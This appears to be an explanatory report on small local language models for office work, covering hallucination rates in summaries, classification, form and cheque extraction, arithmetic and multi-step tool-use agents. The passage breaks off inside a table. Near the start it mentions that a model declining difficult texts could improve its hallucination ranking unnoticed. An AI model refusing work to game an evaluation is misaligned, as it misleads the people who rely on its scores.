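The best-known ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. Each model is told to summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, using only the text supplied. A detection program compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts the whole summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5. It leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise, but reports the share it did summarise separately, so that refusing difficult texts can't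 improve a model's ranking unnoticed.

CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reproduces Vectara's results from May 2026. The last column shows how many faulty summaries to expect in a batch of 200.

| Model | Total parameters | Faulty summaries (%) | Expected in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 4.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (hosted) | undisclosed | 5.5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (hosted) | undisclosed | 9.3 | 19 |
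| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | undisclosed | 9.8 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | undisclosed | 10.4 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (hosted) | undisclosed | 12.0 | 24 |

An office that summarised 200 similar documents would expect 11 faulty summaries with GPT-5.4 Mini (200 × 0.055) and 24 with Claude Opus 4.7 (200 × 0.12). Because of chance, the actual number would usually fall between about 5 and 17 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and between about 15 and 33 for Claude Opus 4.7. The office would have to check the summaries to find the faulty ones.

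CodingFleet concludes that smaller models are often more truthful. That may be true of hosted models, but their makers don't publish the sizes, and a model called "Mini" could have far more than 20 billion parameters. None of the rates in the table is for a small model as defined here. Vectara ranked IBM's Granite 4 close behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a rate of 3.3%, but the Granite 4 family includes models above and below 20 billion parameters.

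The evidence suggests that size matters most among the smallest models. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* found more unsupported content in summaries by Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B than in those by larger models. Among bigger models, size is a poor guide to how often summaries contain unsupported content. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which ranks models using a different checker, gives rates of 17.0% for Mistral Small 24B, 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B and 15.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Size probably matters less for summarising than for answering from memory because the article supplies the facts.

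Reasoning may make summaries worse. CodingFleet lists 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 11.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The checkers themselves are unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B has a hallucination rate of 4.1% in Vectara's ranking and 16.4% in FaithJudge's, which tests different texts and gives a model judge examples of errors that people have marked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, reports that both trained detectors and model judges still have difficulty finding unsupported statements. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one ranking than for predicting how many errors an office will see.

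An unsupported statement in a summary can still be true. If an article mentions Lyon and the summary adds that it is in France, the addition is true but doesn't come from the article. The opposite problem is omission, as when an accurate summary of a contract leaves out the penalty for late payment.

### Long documents and meetings

Summaries get less faithful as documents get longer. Vectara sorted its articles, which run up to 32,000 tokens, into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. Rates were also consistently higher for complex texts, such as a technical manual, than for simple news stories.

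Small models have particular trouble telling similar passages apart in very long texts, so they could confuse the third revision of a price quote with the fifth. Google DeepMind tested its Gemma 4 models by placing eight similar items in about 128,000 tokens of text and asking for one of them. The 31B model averaged 66.4%, the 12B model 43.4%, E4B 25.4% and E2B 19.1%.

The gap is smaller on AA-LCR, a test of answering questions about long documents. Alibaba reports scores of 57.0% for Qwen3.5 4B, 63.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and 72.7% for GPT-5.2.

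Most meetings are much shorter than these texts. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. Meetings are difficult to summarise because people change their minds. If someone proposes a launch on 3 March and the group later settles on 17 March, a summary with the earlier date may pass an automatic check because that date appears in the transcript. Splitting a long transcript into parts for a small model can cause the same mistake, since the proposal and the decision may end up in different parts. Vectara's articles don't test this, so its rates may not apply to meetings.

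### Other languages and translation

Models learn mostly from English text, and working in other languages hurts small models more than large ones. IBM's Granite 4.1 3B model scored 67.0% on a multiple-choice exam in English and 57.6% on a version in many languages, a gap of 9.4 points. The gap was 9.0 points for the 8B model and 6.5 for the 30B model. Multiple-choice questions test understanding more than writing.

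*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested a task closer to writing, in which models turned lists of facts into sentences. Another model rated how faithful the sentences were to the facts, on a scale up to 5. With English prompts, large models averaged 4.97 and small ones 4.70. In Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with few speakers, large models averaged 4.85, while small ones fell to 1.43. The large models' writing became clumsy, scoring 3.53 for fluency, but they mostly kept the facts right. A user can't judge from results in French or German how a small model will do in a language with little text online.

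A translation can read well and still add or change facts. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) had models translate 20 discharge letters from French into English. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of the translations by Meditron3-Phi4, a 14B model adapted for medicine. Phi-4, the general model it was based on, did best on an automatic comparison of meaning, so the medical training probably damaged Meditron3-Phi4's ability to translate.

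### What readers thought of local drafts

The same hospital study is one of the few in which professionals rated drafts by models of this size. Xu and colleagues tested six models at a university hospital in Lausanne, five with 8 to 14 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. The models rewrote 14 discharge letters in plain French for patients. Two French-speaking clinicians mostly rated the results between dissatisfied and neutral, and no model was consistently satisfactory.

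The result is discouraging, but it comes from older models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on a demanding task. The researchers did not fine-tune the models or give them examples. Patient data could not leave the hospital, so the study had no hosted model for comparison and doesn't show whether the clinicians would have been happier with one.

Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, did make that comparison, but with a local model far above 20 billion parameters. Twenty-one data specialists each read three plans for managing research data, the kind American grant applicants must submit. Only 19.0% were satisfied with the plan by Llama 3.3 70B, which ran on two graphics cards, compared with 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a hosted model from 2025, and 42.9% for plans written by researchers.

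Automatic scores barely showed this difference. When Zeinali and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the drafts were to official examples, Llama averaged 0.61 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.64. Llama did worst on the sections about where to store the data and who may use it, which require knowledge of the funder's rules. A user could paste those rules into the prompt, but the study doesn't show how much that would help.

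Ratings also depend on what researchers ask and who does the rating. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each pair with one by a physician and one by a language model. The study found no difference in total quality scores, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, physicians rated a fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, with 47 billion parameters, above larger models that had not been fine-tuned, but agreement between them was low.

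The largest studies of business writing tend to cover only frontier models. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading hosted models on 413 questions for European executives, and experts spent more than 4,000 hours rating the answers. Hardly any studies have had office workers rate emails, reports or meeting notes from current small models such as Qwen3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B. It is therefore unknown how often people could send such drafts unchanged, or whether correcting them takes less time than writing from scratch.

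## Classifying, extracting and querying business data

A model needs little stored knowledge to sort an email into a queue or copy a total from an invoice, because the text it needs is in the prompt. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which describes a financial research assistant, measured the effect of putting data in the prompt. Mistral-7B, an older model of about 7 billion parameters, was asked for the current prices of ten stocks. Without any data, it didn't come within 5% of the price for any of them. With live quotes in the prompt, it got all ten right.

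The answers are also short, so a model has few chances to make a mistake and a laptop can produce them quickly. Most businesses have old records with the right answers, so they can count a model's errors on those records before relying on it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily emails are about returns. A program that never sends anything to the returns queue would be 95% accurate for that queue, even though it would miss all 50.

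Now suppose a small model sends 60 emails to the returns queue, and 45 of them belong there. F1, the score used earlier for relation extraction, combines precision (the share of the model's choices that were right) and recall (the share of the real cases that it found):

precision = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

recall = 45 ÷ 50 = 90%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.82

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A program that sends every email to the returns queue has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%, so its F1 is only 0.10. When there are several labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each one and average the results, so a label with ten emails counts as much as one with 500.

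The same measures work for extraction. Recall falls when a model leaves an invoice's due date blank, and precision falls when it invents a due date for an invoice that has none. A wrong date usually lowers both. F1 weights missed cases and false alarms equally, which often doesn't suit a business. For example, the shop would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a report of an overheating charger.

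### Sorting text into categories

Political scientists sort text much as the shop sorts email. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared five local and four hosted models on 34 such tasks, including deciding whether a tweet is uncivil and which policy area a party platform covers. Most tasks had 500 items. The local models ran on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory, with reasoning mode off. The hosted models were the versions available in May 2026, and some of their makers have since released stronger ones.

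Hilbig compared the best hosted model with the best local one on each of 34 tasks. The hosted model led by 0.015 F1 on average, and the local one matched or beat it on 9 tasks. Hilbig selected the best models for each task after seeing the results, which a user can't do. The comparison also provides little evidence about small models, because only one of the five local models has fewer than 20 billion parameters.

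| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 0.608 | 74.9 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 0.629 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 0.639 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 | 0.593 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0.648 | 77.0 |
| **Hosted** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | undisclosed | 0.668 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 0.660 | 77.5 |
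| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | 0.647 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | undisclosed | 0.632 | 74.8 |

Qwen3 14B trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.060 F1, four times the headline gap. Its accuracy is less than three points below Sonnet's and equal to GPT-5.4 nano's, so many of its extra errors were probably on rare labels. It scored highest of all nine models at judging whether news articles were relevant to politics or conflict and at sorting American protests into four types. Its F1 on the protest task was only 0.499, so that task was hard for every model. Part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about such labels, and an uncivil tweet is harder to recognise than an email about a late parcel.

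The number of labels matters more than the subject. On tasks with short instructions and fewer than three labels in regular use, the best hosted model scored 0.740 and the best local one 0.735. On tasks with at least eight labels, or several answers per item, the best hosted score was 0.605 and the best local score was 0.555. The shop's five queues fall between these two kinds of task. A company with 40 complaint codes could have a small model choose among five broad groups first and then among the codes in the chosen group, although a mistake in the first step would carry over to the second.

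Putting ten items in one prompt made the local models 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, but Gemma 4 26B A4B then gave unusable replies for 72% of the items on one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% on another. With one item per prompt, fewer than one reply in a thousand was unusable. Hilbig suggests trying several models on 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases. That is enough to rule out a bad model, but the paired tests described earlier show that it is usually too few to tell two good ones apart.

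### Putting a model inside a database query

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can list every email from November almost instantly, but it can't tell whether an email reports an overheating charger. BlendSQL, which Glenn and Samuel (2026) describe in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, lets a user put a question for a language model inside an ordinary query. For the shop, one might look like this:

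```
SELECT id FROM emails
WHERE received >= '2026-11-01'
AND {{LLMMap('Does this report an overheating charger?', body)}} = TRUE
LIMIT 20
```

The part in double braces goes to the model, which reads one email at a time, and the database runs the rest of the query. Constrained decoding limits the model's reply to true or false.

If the archive holds 200,000 emails, asking the model about each one would take hours. BlendSQL first applies the date condition, which might leave 20,000. It then removes duplicates, so the model reads each distinct text only once. The query is limited to 20 results, so BlendSQL stops once it has them. If one November email in 100 reports an overheating charger, finding 20 takes about 2,000 model calls. A query that counts all such emails can't stop early and would need up to 20,000 calls.

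Glenn and Samuel tested four models from Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families, all under 20 billion parameters, on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The main comparison was between Gemma 4 E4B, which has about 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, and the average of four other database systems that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model from 2025. The queries came from SemBench, a benchmark with text, images and sound recordings on subjects such as film reviews, online shopping and used cars.

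Five runs of the benchmark cost $226.64 with the hosted model, which was billed by the token, and $0.58 with the local one, a 390-fold difference. Glenn and Samuel priced the local runs at $0.18 an hour, the cost of renting the same card, so $0.58 pays for a little over three hours.

Only part of the saving comes from the model, because the software differs too. At least three of the four other systems don't remove duplicates first, and at least one can't stop early. On one query that compares pairs of film reviews, BlendSQL took 0.6 seconds, while the others averaged 149 seconds and cost about 20,000 times as much. Cheaper computing alone can't explain a gap that large. Making fewer calls would also lower the bill for a hosted model, so a company that already pays for one could save a lot by changing its queries.

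On text, the small model's results were similar in quality to those of the hosted systems. Glenn and Samuel report that it won or tied on 57% of queries, with 18 wins, 13 ties and 23 losses. On the text-only film reviews, it averaged 0.72 out of 1 and the hosted systems 0.74. On the shopping data, which includes product photos, the scores were 0.60 and 0.67. Constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output, raised its score by 0.35 when it had to put customer complaints about cars into one of 24 categories.

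The model did worst on audio. One query was meant to find damaged cars from the sound of their engines. The model answered false for every recording, so the query returned an empty list and scored 0, while the hosted systems scored 1.00. A user could easily take the empty list to mean that no cars were damaged. Testing a query like this on a few records that ought to match can expose the failure before anyone relies on the results.

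### Reading forms, invoices and contracts

Many current small models can read images as well as text, so they can take a scanned page directly. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested this at IBM with 1,777 American government forms. A program had filled in the forms with invented names, dates and amounts, so the researchers knew nearly all the right answers. The hosted models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have replaced them.

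| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Fields right (%) | Forms with every field right (%) | Fields right, blurry image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 65.3 | 13.7 | – |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 2 | 85.6 | 42.4 | 80.9 |
| NuExtract 2.0 2B (trained for extraction) | 2 | 90.8 | 52.7 | – |
| Ministral 14B | 14 | 94.8 | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8 | 96.6 | 78.2 | 56.9 |
| **Hosted** | | | | |
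| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 94.8 | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 98.0 | 82.8 | 96.3 |

Qwen3-VL 8B got 96.6% of fields right, more than GPT-4o and nearly as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a typical form has 11 fields, and 78% of forms were entirely correct. If errors fell at random, only about 68% would have been (0.966^11). The errors therefore cluster on certain forms, which makes them a little easier to find.

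These were clean, typed, single-page forms. Cutting the resolution from 200 dots per inch to 50 lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's score by 40 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than two. An office that uses a small model should therefore check its scanner settings first. If a document already contains text, keeping the columns in place also helps. Qwen3-VL 8B got 88.0% of fields right from plain text, 94.4% from text with the original spacing, and 97.1% from the spaced text and the image together.

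Character-recognition software can turn a scan into text for a language model, but its mistakes carry over into the model's results. In *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), the older Gemma 7B extracted values from receipts with an F1 of 0.85 on clean text and between 0.56 and 0.81 on text produced by such software.

The smallest models often fail because they get the output format wrong, not because they misread the document. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 34.2%, largely because it returned parts of the template it was supposed to fill in. Some templates defined a group of fields once and referred back to it. When the researchers wrote those groups out in full, the model's score on the affected forms rose from 27.4% to 91.8%. Hosted models also fail on very long templates. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other frontier models on a financial template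 with 369 fields, and none produced valid output. Asking for 20 fields at a time would probably work better.

Fine-tuning helps when every document follows the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 artificial cheques. Without fine-tuning, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 of 0.921, and GPT-5 had 0.928. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, the 7B model reached 0.985 and got all four fields right on 88.9% of the cheques, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5. The 3B version did almost as well. The hosted models had no such examples, as in the relation extraction study described earlier. Most of their errors were on the date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the dates but also returned other text that looked like a date, so its precision was only 31%.

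The trained 3B model then read 400 Indian cheques in a different layout and gave the same date, 06/05/2024, for every one. All its training examples were from 2024. Its F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. The date was plausible for any single cheque, so a clerk checking them one at a time might not have noticed anything wrong. A business that tunes a model on its current suppliers' invoices should test it on invoices from an unfamiliar supplier before relying on it.

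Contracts are longer, and the answer may depend on several clauses. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared a model made by their employer, the legal-software company Onit, with five hosted models on 24 contracts. Onit's model had the highest F1 score, 0.842, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.820. Onit calls the model small because few of its parameters are active at a time, but doesn't give the total. The model ran on two data-centre cards, so the result is not evidence about models that run on a laptop.

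In the study, accuracy varied widely between fields. Onit's model had an F1 of 0.99 for party names and 0.33 for annual contract value. No model exceeded 0.48 on annual value, which a reader often has to work out from monthly fees or a price list. The scoring didn't convert between currency formats, so some right answers may have been counted as wrong.

### Arithmetic in text and in code

A language model doing arithmetic in text predicts digits the same way it predicts words. In *FinVeriQA*, Mistral-7B answered every financial problem with a number, and 29% of its answers were right. In one problem, revenue fell from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, a change of −9.4%, but the model answered +6.8%. The newer Ministral 3 8B got 72% right, and whenever it got a change in value wrong, it had left out the minus sign.

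School mathematics is difficult for small models too. Powers and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B solved 67.5% of problems for 13- and 14-year-olds, and Qwen3 4B, again with reasoning mode off, solved 78.3%. Both models scored well below their results on the probability questions mentioned earlier.

The usual remedy is to have the model write code and let the computer do the arithmetic. In *FinVeriQA*, Python gave exact results and was about 540,000 times faster than Mistral-7B. The model still has to pick the right numbers and operation. In *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3 4B wrote programs to answer questions about tables, with extra rules in the prompt based on its earlier mistakes. Qwen3 got 70.8% right, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old hosted model. Since the computer would have done the arithmetic correctly, most of the remaining errors were probably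 in choosing rows, columns or formulas.

In a spreadsheet, the model can write a formula such as `=(C2-B2)/B2`. Someone can check it once and copy it to 5,000 rows. If the model filled in 5,000 percentages itself, someone would have to check each one.

Large spreadsheets are hard even for hosted models. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) found none accurate enough to answer questions about financial spreadsheets without supervision. On a file covering 152 companies and eight funds, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered 55% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82%. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested complete jobs, such as building a financial model or finding the errors in one. The three best closed models completed 24% to 35% of the tasks, and the open-weight models, which included larger ones, completed 7% to 17%. A small model can help with a formula but is unlikely to build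 a reliable budget by itself.

### Questions that need several documents

Models usually do worse when the same kind of material is spread over more pages. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on 13 tasks. Average scores were lower on documents of two to five pages than on single pages, by 15 points for copying out text, 6 for summaries and 5 for questions about tables. Only classification got easier, probably because extra pages give more clues to the label.

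The study also found that copying out a page's text and understanding it are separate skills. The 7B model olmOCR-2, built to read scanned text, scored 81.5 for copying out a page, compared with 73.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a hosted model. For picking out names, places and similar items, olmOCR-2 scored 24.2 and Gemini scored 50.9. An office could use a model like olmOCR-2 to produce the text and a different small model to extract the details.

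Open-ended questions combine several of these jobs. Suppose the manager asks why returns rose in November. A small model can label the reason given in each of 800 emails, and a database can count the reasons by product and week. Someone then has to decide whether 40 complaints about a loose kettle lid matter more than three about a smoking charger. Most of the tests described here have fixed answers, so they provide little evidence of how well small models make such judgements.

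### When errors cancel and when they don't

In a count, missed items and wrongly included items partly cancel out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails in October are about late deliveries, and 300 of 1,000 in November. A model finds 90% of them and wrongly includes 2.5% of the other emails. It counts 180 + 20 = 200 in October and 270 + 18 = 288 in November. A manager using these counts sees a rise of 44% instead of 50% and draws the same conclusion.

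If the shop has measured those two error rates on labelled emails, it can also correct the total:

true number ≈ (number counted − f × N) ÷ (r − f)

Here N is the number of emails, r is the recall (0.9) and f is the share of other emails that the model wrongly includes (0.025). For November, this gives (288 − 25) ÷ 0.875, or about 300. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. For example, if a courier goes on strike and customers start writing about it in new ways, the model may miss more of their emails.

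Errors in payments don't cancel out. If one person receives £9,100 instead of £1,900, underpaying someone else doesn't correct the mistake, and a dropped minus sign can turn a refund into a bill. The trained 7B model in the cheque study had an F1 of 0.992 for amounts, which means about 8 in every 1,000 were wrong, assuming that it gave one amount per cheque. A system that combined character recognition with the hosted GPT-4.1 scored 0.994, or about 6 wrong in every 1,000, so paying for a larger model would hardly have reduced the risk.

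Ordinary software can catch many of these errors. It can check that the lines of an invoice add up to the total and that the total matches the purchase order. It should also check account numbers. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B was reasonably competitive with Google's hosted Gemini models on invoices, but that the models did much worse on international bank account numbers (IBANs) than on other fields. An IBAN contains two check digits, so a program can detect any single misread digit before payment. This check won't catch a valid IBAN copied from the wrong part of the page, so the program should also compare the number with the one on file for that supplier and hold the payment if they differ.

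## Tool use and tasks of many steps

A model can sort an email or read an invoice in one answer, but handling a refund request takes several actions, each depending on the result of the one before. The model takes these actions through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as search a database.

### From one call to a chain

The software first lists the available tools in the prompt, with a name, a short description and the required fields for each. Suppose a customer asks the shop where order 48213 is. The model writes:

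`{"tool": "find_order", "order_number": "48213"}`

It then stops. The program running the model checks the request, searches the order database and adds the result to the model's context:

`{"item": "kettle", "price": 35, "ordered": "2026-11-12", "promised": "2026-11-20", "delivered": null}`

The model runs again on the longer text and can now generate a reply telling the customer that the kettle should have arrived on 20 November. Constrained decoding can make sure the request names a real tool and fills in every field, but it can't stop the model from copying the order number wrongly.

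If the customer then asks for a refund, the model has to look up the refund policy, work out how late the kettle is, prepare a £35 payment and draft an email. A model that counts the delay from the order date instead of the promised date could make every later call correctly and still refund a customer who isn't entitled to the money.

As with the coding agents described earlier, one wrong step can ruin the whole job. The chance of finishing n steps is then p^n, where p is the chance of getting each step right.

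| Right at each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A model that gets 95% of single calls right is only 4 points behind one that gets 99%, but on tasks that need ten correct calls in a row, the gap grows to about 30 points.

If a model that gets 95% of steps right notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and it finishes ten steps 78% of the time. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent ordering an iPad through a company's service system. Its first requests failed because of misplaced quotation marks and wrong addresses. It saved the order in a file, tried other addresses and completed the purchase. In the paper's logs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, error messages were about as common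 in successful tasks as in failed ones, so these errors seem to have done little harm. But a mistake such as counting from the wrong date produces no error message, so the agent has no reason to go back and correct it.

### AgentFloor's six levels

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tests how far small models get as jobs become more complicated. It has 30 tasks, five on each of six levels:

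1. following instructions without tools
2. making one tool call
3. making two calls, where the second uses the result of the first
4. choosing what to do next on the basis of a result
5. combining several sources that may conflict
6. planning about ten calls while keeping to a set of constraints

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5, in 16,542 runs. The models used tools to search and compare records in a small invented database, so a changed website or a failed connection couldn't affect the score. Karmakar and Chatterjee also reworded the tasks to see whether the phrasing mattered. A run passed only if the model gave the right answer, made the required tool calls and did nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool.

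The table gives the percentage of runs each model passed. It leaves out two of the larger models and a 0.27B model that passed none.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | No tools | One call | Two calls | Choosing next step | Several sources | Long planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 | 76 | 69 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 34 |
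| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 44 |
| Granite 4 3B | 3 | 84 | 80 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 72 | 88 | 56 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 43 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 4 | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 | 49 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 8 | 68 | 96 | 76 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 46 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 | 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 80 | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
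| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 88 | 92 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | | | | | |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 96 | 93 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 | 60 |
| **Hosted** | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | undisclosed | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 | 60 |

When both models attempted the same version of a task, Gemma 4 26B passed 60.0% of runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. An equivalence test showed that the models were equivalent to within ten percentage points, both overall and on single tool calls. GPT-5 was better at long planning, where it passed 10% of runs and Gemma passed 0%. The samples were too small to tell whether the models were equivalent on the three levels between single calls and long planning.

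The overall tie depends partly on one task. GPT-5 failed all nine attempts to summarise an incident, mostly because it used technical terms that the marking program didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this against GPT-5, since smaller models passed the same task, but a human reader might have accepted the summaries. If those nine runs had counted as passes, GPT-5 would have led by 63% to 60%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the tie doesn't show how far Gemma is behind the best hosted models now.

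Ministral 3 8B did best among the models below 20 billion parameters and scored 55% overall. It matched GPT-5 on two-call chains and on choosing the next step, but trailed it by 14 points on single calls and 26 on combining sources. On a Mac it needed about 7 seconds of running time for each task it passed, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-5.

Adding a second call did not change this model's pass rate (84% on both levels), but the rate fell to 56% when the model had to choose what to do next. GPT-5's pass rate also fell by about 30 points at that stage. The number of steps is therefore only part of what makes a job hard. An office could make some jobs easier by using ordinary software for the decisions, such as whether a parcel is late enough for a refund.

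Among the small models, size was a poor predictor of rank. Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia's 4B model, slightly outscored Qwen3 14B. Ministral 3 14B did far worse than the 8B version, which Karmakar and Chatterjee can't explain. They suspect that a technical fault lowered the score of Mistral Small, which passed 93% of single calls but only 16% of two-call chains. The software may have presented the tools in a format that the model wasn't trained on, as happened with gpt-oss on coding tests.

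The next table shows the smallest model that was reliable at each level. Karmakar and Chatterjee count a model as reliable only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above the target.

| Level | At least 70% | At least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Qwen3 0.6B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
| One call | Granite 4 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
| Two calls | Qwen3.5 2B | none |
| Choosing next step, several sources, long planning | none | none |

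On the top three levels, no model, including GPT-5, reached 60% by this standard. Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B narrowly missed the 80% target on two-call chains. The intervals account for different wordings of the same five tasks, but not for different tasks, so a model could be less reliable on a company's own work. The smallest reliable model at one level may be weak at another. For example, Qwen3.5 2B is good at two-call chains but passed only 44% of runs that needed no tools.

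### Why one remedy didn't suit every model

GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B had the same overall score but failed in different ways. The table shows the percentage of each model's runs on the long planning tasks that fell into each category.

| What happened | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10 | 0 |
| Gave up after at least two successful calls | 39 | 23 |
| Gave up after one call or none | 24 | 0 |
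| Completed only part of the task | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of steps | 8 | 41 |
| Called a tool that didn't exist | 0 | 36 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee tried several changes to the set-up. On one purchasing task, Ministral 3 8B made the right calls but wrote its decision as ordinary text instead of using the tool for submitting it. After they added a sentence to the prompt saying that it must use that tool, it succeeded in all five runs, up from none. The same sentence did not help four other models, because they went wrong before they had a decision to submit.

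Doubling the number of steps allowed raised GPT-5's passes on the same task from one in nine to four in nine, but hardly changed its results on other tasks. It usually stopped long before it reached the limit. With more steps, Gemma might only have made more calls to tools that don't exist.

Turning off reasoning mode raised Qwen3 32B's pass rate on chains of two tool calls by 12 points and lowered Qwen3 14B's by the same amount. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the 14B model needed to write out how the two calls fitted together, while the 32B model did not, so its reasoning only used up its output limit.

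Every model tested did worse when told to plan first, then carry out the plan, then submit, even though this sounds like the most sensible remedy. Ministral 3 8B lost 33 points overall. It followed the instruction not to call any tools while planning, wrote a careful plan, and stopped without carrying it out. It therefore makes sense to check where a failing agent's runs end before rewriting its prompt.

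### Personal assistants

In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) present OpenJarvis, a program that runs a personal assistant on the user's own machine to manage emails, calendars, research and files. They tested it with local and hosted models on eight benchmarks with 508 tasks in total. The best local model scored within 3.2 points of the best hosted one, but its 122 billion parameters take up about 122 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits each.

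The table shows three of the benchmarks and the average of all eight, in per cent. PinchBench covers everyday assistant work such as scheduling and email, and GAIA consists of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | PinchBench | Customer service | GAIA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 8 | 28.0 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 |
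| Gemma 4 E4B | about 8 | 85.0 | 56.1 | 28.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 96.8 | 77.1 | 35.0 | 67.4 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 52.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 50.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 80.3 |
| **Hosted** | | | | | |
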